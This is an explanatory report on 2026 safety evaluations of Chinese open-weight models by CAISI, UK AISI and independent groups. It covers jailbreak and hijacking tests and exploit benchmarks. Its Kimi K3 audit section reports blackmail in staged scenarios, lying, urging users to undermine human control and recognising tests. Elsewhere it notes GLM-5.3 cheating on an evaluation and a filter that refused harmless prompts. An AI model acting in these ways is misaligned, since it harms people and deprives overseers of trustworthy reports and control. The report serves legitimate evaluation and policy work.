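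To test GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards, CAISI sent it 30 single requests for help with attacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), but even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench. Each task was to build a working attack on a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model did not refuse any of them, even though a task could run to 300 turns. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request is not openly malicious. Whether a model should refuse such tasks is debatable. Defenders also build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and refusals can hinder them, as Claude's had hindered Hugging Face's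 defenders.

GLM-5.2 also performed worse at this work than the best closed models. Across the full ExploitBench, it completed 21% of the possible steps towards a complete exploit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answer was, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even though it might be useless to an attacker.

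The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their hosts' filters on, as the public would use them, and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone would run it on their own hardware. The results realistically compare what a user can get from each model, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models, though not as long as the closed American models. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions.

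CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in safeguards intact and did not retrain it, whereas OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### What ten tasks can establish

Zero refusals in ten tasks does not mean that GLM-5.2 never refuses such tasks. Suppose its true refusal rate is r. The chance that it gets through ten tasks without refusing any is (1 − r)^10. The largest rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is the solution of

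(1 − r)^10 = 0.05, which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26.

CAISI's result is therefore consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 5%, CAISI would have needed 59 tasks without a refusal.

The calculation also treats the ten tasks as a random sample of exploit work, but all of them concern flaws in the same software. GLM-5.2 might respond differently if asked to attack a hospital's network or a power station. CAISI's result is strong evidence that the model usually helps with this type of task, which is enough to show that its safeguards are incomplete.

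### Why the British estimate is shorter

UK AISI tested the same two models and found a smaller gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The table compares AISI's results with CAISI's.

| Evaluator | Model | What it tested | Closest closed model | Lag |
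|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four subject areas | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
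| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's eight-month figure is an average over mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, while Britain's AISI measured only cybersecurity and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, whereas AISI compares open models with closed ones. Both institutes measured GLM-5.2's cyber skills and found them similar to those of Opus 4.6. Because they used different tasks, their agreement makes each result more credible.

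The lag in the British figures also varies with the type of task. The short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, and each model gets five attempts. The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill. The simulated networks also have no defenders.

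AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to look for flaws in their own systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Four months is a short time for a large organisation to fix its software, and the real lag could be slightly shorter because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. AISI could not say whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

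### Objections to CAISI's evaluations

Outsiders cannot check some of the most important results because PortBench, the hijacking test and both sets of safeguard questions are private. Secrecy protects them from contamination, but anyone who doubts the 44% for V4 Pro can't rerun the test, even though they can download the model. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but in July it still gave only a short summary.

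Outsiders can use the same weights and settings to repeat the public tests, including GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, but these are mostly the tests on which the Chinese models look strongest. Other evaluators can also write their own tests, as UK AISI did for cyber skills and the nonprofit SaferAI did in its separate test of GLM-5.2.

CAISI also has a conflict of interest when it judges Chinese models. Its focus areas, according to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), include promoting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. When the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that embarrassed him.

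CAISI's main answer to concerns about bias is that it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not have picked tests because the model did badly on them. This is a good safeguard against selective reporting, but readers have to trust CAISI because the evaluation does not point to a public record of the commitment. The original choice of tests could also have been biased. The findings are more reassuring, because CAISI reported two that do not support the case for buying American models: V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well.

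CAISI's cost comparison could also be challenged for understating V4 Pro's cost advantage. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with a similar rating (749), and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. The average cost was $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

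The choice of American model accounts for much of this difference. CAISI excluded any that cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro or did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. From this comparison, a buyer can learn whether an American company sells something about as good at a similar price, but not how much cheaper V4 Pro is than the larger models it can replace for some tasks. Both institutes used the developers' advertised prices, which someone running a downloaded copy doesn't pay. Their costs depend on processor prices and how fully they use the processors.

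### CAISI stops publishing evaluations

CAISI was already in political trouble when it tested V4 Pro. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let CAISI test their models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

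In June, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally. The GLM-5.2 assessment still appeared in July, so either the instruction allowed exceptions or officials relaxed it for a time.

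Some members of Congress wanted to strengthen the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and double its budget to $20 million a year. Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million.

In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That month five Democratic senators also asked the administration how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. In their letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they argued that an unpredictable process would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

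CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under its new name, the centre worked with two security agencies to write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives developers ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions.

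On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the AP they feared officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre had no permanent director, and its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

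If the account is right, CAISI's results are most vulnerable to White House interference when outsiders can't reproduce them. The White House could withhold a PortBench score, and nobody outside the government would know what it had been. It could not easily suppress or distort a GPQA-Diamond score for an open-weight model, because any well-equipped laboratory could measure it again.

The administration has also withheld key documents about its wider voluntary testing framework from the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

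In mid-November, NIST's news items listed only one model evaluation newer than that of GLM-5.2, a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Later that month, the model assessment shown on the page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) was still that of GLM-5.2.

Demand for this kind of testing has grown. In a joint report published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISI's official duties include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign models, but its published evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no tests for them.

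## Nonprofits and independent researchers test Kimi and GLM models without the developers

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which preceded K3, without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, April 2026) found that the model refused weapons-related requests less often than the comparison models did. Because the weights were public, the researchers did not need Moonshot's agreement to test the model or publish their results, whereas METR had needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss review.

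Z.ai left a similar gap with GLM-5.2 in June. It published scores for coding and other general skills, but CAISI found that it had reported no results on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai could probably have afforded these tests, since its market value was about $65 billion by mid-July.

Two outside security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws in software. CAISI later found it about half as successful as GPT-5.5 at turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Both findings can be right, because building an exploit is a different task from finding a flaw and usually a harder one.

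The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware or rented machines. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers short technical tasks, multistage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short tasks, which fits the British finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long simulated attack than on single skills. Irregular tested the next model, GLM-5.3, in the autumn. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. A tester who looked only at the final answers could mistake such cheating for skill.

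Most of these groups concentrate on cyberattacks and biology, but EuroSafeAI, a group in Zurich, tested an earlier model, GLM-5, for political risks. The group's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* gives the model 96 out of 100 for resisting propaganda and similar harms, 82 for resisting authoritarian uses, 73 for human rights and 0 for resisting false accounts of history. The overall score of 63, which EuroSafeAI rates "Fair", is the average of these four, so the overall rating alone doesn't show the zero.

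### SaferAI finds no refusals

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public interface, without the company's help, and published the results in August 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the main results. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

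Those refusals are a good sign for Anthropic's safeguards, but they make it hard to compare the two models' abilities. If a tester counts refusals as failures, a capable model gets a low score, and if the tester drops the refused tasks, the two models are scored on different tasks. CAISI avoided most of this problem by running its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the hosts' filters switched off. An uninvited nonprofit has no such version of a closed model, so it can measure GLM-5.2's abilities more completely than Opus 4.7's.

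### Why the government recorded refusals and SaferAI did not

SaferAI's result seems to contradict the government's, which says that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. The two groups asked for different things.

| Tester | What it asked for | Copy tested | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Help with attacks, with a stated malicious purpose | Downloaded weights | Refused most requests |
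| CAISI | Working exploits for known flaws | Downloaded weights | Refused none |
| CAISI | Answers to sensitive biology questions | Downloaded weights | Answered more than American models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Z.ai's public interface | Refused none |

The wording of the requests probably explains most of the difference. CAISI deliberately gave its cyber requests a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much cyber work serves both attackers and defenders. Benchmark tasks usually present only a technical problem. GLM-5.2 refused none of the government's own technical tasks either.

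Both results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds more to stated intent than to the danger of the work. This safeguard stops careless or impulsive people, but an attacker who leaves out the reason for the request would often get past it.

The choice of copy could also have affected the results, but if Z.ai had strong filters for this kind of work on its own service, SaferAI should have seen more refusals than the government did, not fewer. Either Z.ai had no such filters on the interface SaferAI used, or SaferAI's tasks did not trigger them.

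Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in, and its head, Clem Delangue, told TechCrunch that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos thinks this claim is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. SaferAI's tests cannot resolve this disagreement because they measured what the model could do and whether it refused, not how attackers and defenders will use it.

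### One auditor tests Kimi K3

SaferAI is an established organisation with staff, whereas *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) has only one named author, Ajay Agarwal. He self-published the audit under the name Anzen Research on August 10, two weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, and nobody has reviewed it.

Agarwal used two hosted copies of K3, so he did not need a large set of processors of his own. Moonshot ran one copy, which he reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Another company, Together, ran the other from the released weights. He ran public tests with Inspect, free testing software that the US government also uses, and had two closed models grade most of the answers. Anyone with some programming skill and money for the hosts' fees could do much the same.

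The two copies gave very different results.

| Test | Moonshot's copy | Together's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Commits blackmail in a staged workplace scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grading method |
| Stays honest when given a reason to lie (MASK) | 94% | 51% |
| Tries to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refuses unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |

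Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in blackmail rates. Agarwal ran the scenario 100 times on each copy and gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 9.9% for Moonshot's copy. The same kind of calculation for 22 cases out of 100 gives roughly 14% to 31%, so the two ranges do not overlap.

The host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so the audit cannot show how much each contributed to the gap. Moonshot's copy had a filter and used reasoning, meaning that the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Together's copy had no filter, and Agarwal turned reasoning off. He attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to reasoning in one passage and to reasoning and the filter together in another. Running Together's copy again with reasoning on would have shown what that setting does. He would also have needed to check that Together was running the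 weights Moonshot released, which a later section discusses.

A filter on Moonshot's service appears to have caused the refusals. Moonshot's copy returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts in the refusal test, and to 93% of the items that Agarwal classed as harmless in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. A model that declines a request normally writes something. Someone who had tested only Moonshot's service might have concluded that K3 itself was far too cautious.

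A filter also distorted one of the comparison scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26% on the biology part of WMDP, about the same as random guessing on four-choice questions, because its host had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 65% on the remaining 516.

### K3 recognises the test

The blackmail scenario comes from published research by Anthropic, and K3's training data probably included descriptions of it. Agarwal read 100 of K3's runs himself and found that the output in every one included a statement that K3 was being tested. The phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the test, appeared in 42 of the runs, and Anthropic's name appeared in 53.

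The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how K3 would behave in a real office. But recognising the test did not guarantee good behaviour. On Together's copy, K3 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs and still committed blackmail in about a quarter of them. When the same copy had a chance to leak information in another scenario, it recognised the test in only 36% of runs and never leaked anything.

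Small groups are especially exposed to this problem because they rely on public tests, which are free and come ready to run.

### Checking the published logs

Agarwal published logs of the individual runs and the code that draws his charts, so readers can find mistakes without repeating the whole audit. The logs omit K3's answers to the individual questions in the two knowledge tests. Agarwal acknowledges this later in the audit, although he claims at the front that all logs are public. Readers can recount the comparison models' scores on these tests, but not K3's.

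Those missing logs matter because some of the numbers don't match. The results section gives K3 88.9% on 1,273 biology questions, while the list of runs at the end gives 89.1% on 6,365 answers. Since 6,365 is exactly five times 1,273, Agarwal may have run the test five times and reported one of the runs. That difference is tiny, but there is a larger one for unsafe prompts in the refusal test. The list of runs gives 44%, while the results section gives 98% for one copy and 86.5% for the other. A different scoring method may account for this gap, but the audit doesn't explain it.

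Agarwal also checked his automated graders against his own reading of the 100 blackmail runs. He had marked all 100 as showing awareness of the test. One grader agreed on 93 and the other on 73, apparently because the graders saw only the first 6,000 characters of each run. The usual statistic for agreement between two raters, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and it comes out near zero when one rater gives the same answer every time. Agarwal therefore used a simpler formula, where p is the share of cases on which the raters agree:

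adjusted agreement = 2p − 1

This gives 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86 for the first grader and 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46 for the second. The graders missed some cases, but the check can't measure how often they would report awareness where there was none, because the sample contained no such case. The 100 labels also come from one person who knew what he was looking for.

Despite these faults, the audit is a useful warning to other testers. Its main claim is that a single score for K3 means little unless readers know the host, filter and settings that produced it. The large gaps between the two copies support this claim, although their causes remain unclear. A second tester needs to confirm the audit's individual percentages before anyone relies on them.

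### What outside testers lack

Hardware is the first shortage these groups face, even for models smaller than K3. According to Irregular, GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they need about 750 GB of memory, or six H200 processors. Groups that can afford only one processor have to test weaker models. On a chart by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, the best open model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below the top, and the best that fits on one server 10 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

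Groups that use a hosted copy instead, as Agarwal did, usually can't retrain the model. SaferAI's and Agarwal's results therefore don't show what an attacker could do by retraining GLM-5.2 or K3. The effect of such retraining was the main question in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

Outside testers also struggle to determine whether a model would help someone cause harm in practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways of testing for misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful help from the model, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Automated tests are by far the easiest for a small group to run, and they make up nearly all of Agarwal's audit.

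*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial conducted before a model's release. In it, 527 people without expert knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 specialists graded them. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial did not test real attacks. In follow-up testing, a version of the model with added safeguards no longer exceeded the danger thresholds. A nonprofit could in principle run such a trial on an open model, but it would have to recruit the specialists and store hundreds of attack plans securely.

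The specialists are hard to replace because someone has to know whether a dangerous answer is correct. The reference material needed to check it may be classified, or too hazardous to share with a small group that can't store it securely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that larger evaluators often keep their methods secret for the same reason, which makes their findings harder for others to verify or compare. An outside group may therefore be unable to check its own tests against theirs.

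Outside testers also lack access to training records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. Without training records, some serious accusations remain unresolved. Axios reported that Graphistry's researchers suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Similar answers are some evidence of copying, but a model can also pick up another model's habits from AI-written text on the web. Z.ai's records would help to settle the matter, but Graphistry can't require Z.ai to share them.

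Developers don't have to answer these testers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios about the distillation claim or to TechCrunch about SaferAI's findings. Agarwal invited Moonshot to comment on August 6 and had received no reply when he published four days later, though that is little time for a company to check an audit by someone it may not know.

### Terms of use and a safe harbour

While testing Moonshot's model, Agarwal sent biology questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison and used another OpenAI model as a grader. Agarwal says he found on August 8 that OpenAI had revoked his access key for "prohibitive biological use". He searched the logs and found no answers that OpenAI had blocked for this reason, so the test results were apparently unaffected.

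OpenAI's reaction is understandable, because a stranger who sends more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology looks much the same whether they are auditing a model or planning an attack. But a company that cuts off everyone who sends such questions will also cut off the people checking its models and its competitors' models.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, an AI company would promise not to sue them for breaking its terms of use during safety research, and under a technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. The technical safe harbour would have helped Agarwal more, but to offer it, a company needs some way to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent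 bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, and giving suspended researchers a way to appeal.

Someone who tests a downloaded copy has less need of a safe harbour, because there is no account for the developer to suspend and the developer can't see the questions. The tester must still follow the licence that came with the weights, and Moonshot wrote its own for K3, but a host's terms of use don't apply to the part of the test that runs on the tester's own machines. Agarwal's test was subject to the rules of Moonshot, OpenRouter, Together, OpenAI and Anthropic. With enough hardware, he could have run K3 himself and used another open model as the grader, but he would still have needed OpenAI and Anthropic for the comparison with closed models.

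### Reporting flaws in released weights

Researchers who find a flaw also need a way to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes run by developers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system matters because flaws often appear in more than one model. For example, the weakness that Ye and his teammate found in gpt-oss also appeared in o4-mini.

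A safety problem in an open-weight model can affect a great many people. If someone finds a way around K3's refusals, Moonshot and other hosts, such as Together, can add filters to their services, and Moonshot can train the next version differently. But companies that have built K3 into their products may never hear about the problem, since no complete list of them exists, and nobody can change the copies already on private machines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the British institute, which calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

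Closed models have flaws too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, so researchers have good reason to report flaws privately and wait before publishing them.

Waiting achieves less with open weights. It gives hosts time to add protection, perhaps with a separate filter such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that screens text and images against written rules, but it doesn't help with copies whose owners don't install one. A newer model doesn't replace those copies either. Moonshot had already moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) included it, but anyone who preferred K3 could keep using K3.

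How much this matters depends on who would be harmed by the flaw. Publishing a new jailbreak for K3 does little for a criminal who runs his own copy, because he could remove the refusals anyway. It causes more trouble for a company whose customers could use the jailbreak on its K3 chatbot. If a flaw lets a malicious email take over an AI agent, the victim is the person running the model, who would want to know about the flaw and would have good reason to switch to a safer version. A common reporting system could therefore do the most good for flaws of this kind.

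## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are tested before their weights are published

If a tester finds a serious flaw in a model before its weights are published, the developer can retrain the model, offer it only on its own servers or cancel publication. Once other people have copies, the finding can only help people use the model more carefully or defend themselves against it.

In the summer of 2026, outsiders had two chances to test a leading Chinese model before its weights were published. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers for 11 days before releasing the weights, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The British and American institutes tested K3, and Z.ai chose the testers for GLM-5.3.

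### Two governments test the hosted Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. On July 17, the British institute, AISI, planned to test K3 after the weights were published, as it had done with GLM-5.2. On July 23, AISI and the US centre, CAISI, published early results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber skills. The table adds exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

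| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit. The second row counts only the tasks in which a model could run any program on the target, the most serious outcome. CAISI's own report, published the week before, scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment does not explain why its figure differs.

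K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models managed it six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. But even an unreliable model can be useful to an attacker who keeps trying. If the true rate is one in ten, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is

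1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52.

Failed attempts might alert defenders on a real network, but the simulated network has no defenders. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

The American models look especially strong here because the institutes ran them with their hosts' safeguards off, as in CAISI's earlier tests. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is at least as important for deciding whether to publish K3, because attackers could already download GLM-5.2. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so its release would give attackers a stronger tool even though K3 was far behind the best closed models.

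### What access the institutes had

The institutes do not explain in the assessment how they got access to K3. The model was available only through Moonshot's own service until July 27, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The institutes therefore presumably used that service or made a private arrangement with the company. They ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and gave no details.

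CAISI and AISI may have wanted to keep their private tests away from Moonshot. CAISI had run earlier Chinese models on its own servers partly for this reason, and AISI had not used the developers' services for the open models it tested. Neither institute could run K3 on its own servers before the weights were published. CAISI's overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and has a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models.

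American developers who cooperate with CAISI often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The institutes could test K3's skills without such a version because its safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking the simulated network. But without the weights, they could not retrain K3 as an attacker might.

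They also could not check that the hosted model was the one Moonshot was about to publish. They updated the assessment on August 12, when they could have downloaded K3, but in the updated text they still mention the hosting setup and do not describe repeating the tests on the published weights.

### Moonshot publishes on schedule

Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, as promised, four days after the institutes published their results. Nothing public suggests that the results changed the release. The main finding, that K3 was well below the cyber frontier, gave Moonshot little reason to stop. The finding about safeguards was a better reason to wait, but Moonshot could hardly have retrained and retested such a large model in four days. Neither institute had the power to order a delay.

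The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at exploits supports the accusation that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that work. This is possible, but K3's test scores would show the same pattern if Moonshot had spent little effort on exploit training.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

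Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. They also show it scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score and well above K3's, but far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5%.

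Z.ai got these gains by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new base model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another group with enough money and skill could have tried the same thing. Few groups have Z.ai's training software or practice tasks, but the jump from 24% to 54% in two months shows how much a test of a released model can understate what the model could do after further training.

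During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Axios doesn't name the partners, and neither do Tse and colleagues, who later used the release as an example of good practice. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had searched open-source software for flaws with security teams in China. Some of those teams may also have been partners in the two-week test, but this is unconfirmed.

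Accounts also differ on who else could use the model. My Big Plunge reports that it was available from the start through Z.ai's coding products and programming interface. Tse and colleagues describe the partners getting access first and others later. If paying customers had GLM-5.3 on launch day, the public could already use its skills, and the delay only kept people from altering the model or running it where Z.ai couldn't monitor their use. When DeepLearning.AI's article came out, Z.ai had published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, but the full model's weights were still due.

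### What came out of the two weeks

Z.ai published the weights on August 28. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it spent two weeks on safety evaluation and "hardening", or strengthening the model's protections, but gives no details of either. The model card published with the weights lists the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores that Z.ai had announced on August 14. Either the hardening left the skills these tests measure intact, or Z.ai did not rerun the tests. The hardening may instead have made the model refuse more requests, which a comparison of refusals before and after the delay would show.

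The licence is easier to check. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3's licence requires some large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before hosting the model for others. K3's licence also requires large hosting companies to make an agreement with the developer, but that agreement covers their commercial use of the model. Z.ai's condition gives it some influence over the companies most likely to offer GLM-5.3 to the public, but it will not deter a criminal with a private copy.

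Z.ai also opened a public register of software flaws that its models had found. Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and had disclosed 53 of them when it announced GLM-5.3, so outsiders could check the details of about 2%. Keeping the rest secret was sensible, since a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. But once the weights were out, anyone with enough hardware could use GLM-5.3 to search the same projects. Volunteers had little time to repair their software in two weeks, and it's unclear how many of the flaws they had fixed by August 28.

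Z.ai argued that defenders need open tools because attackers already have plenty of targets, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in somewhat supports this argument. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 after publication. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on August 17 that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He could be right even though OpenAI sells closed models and its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

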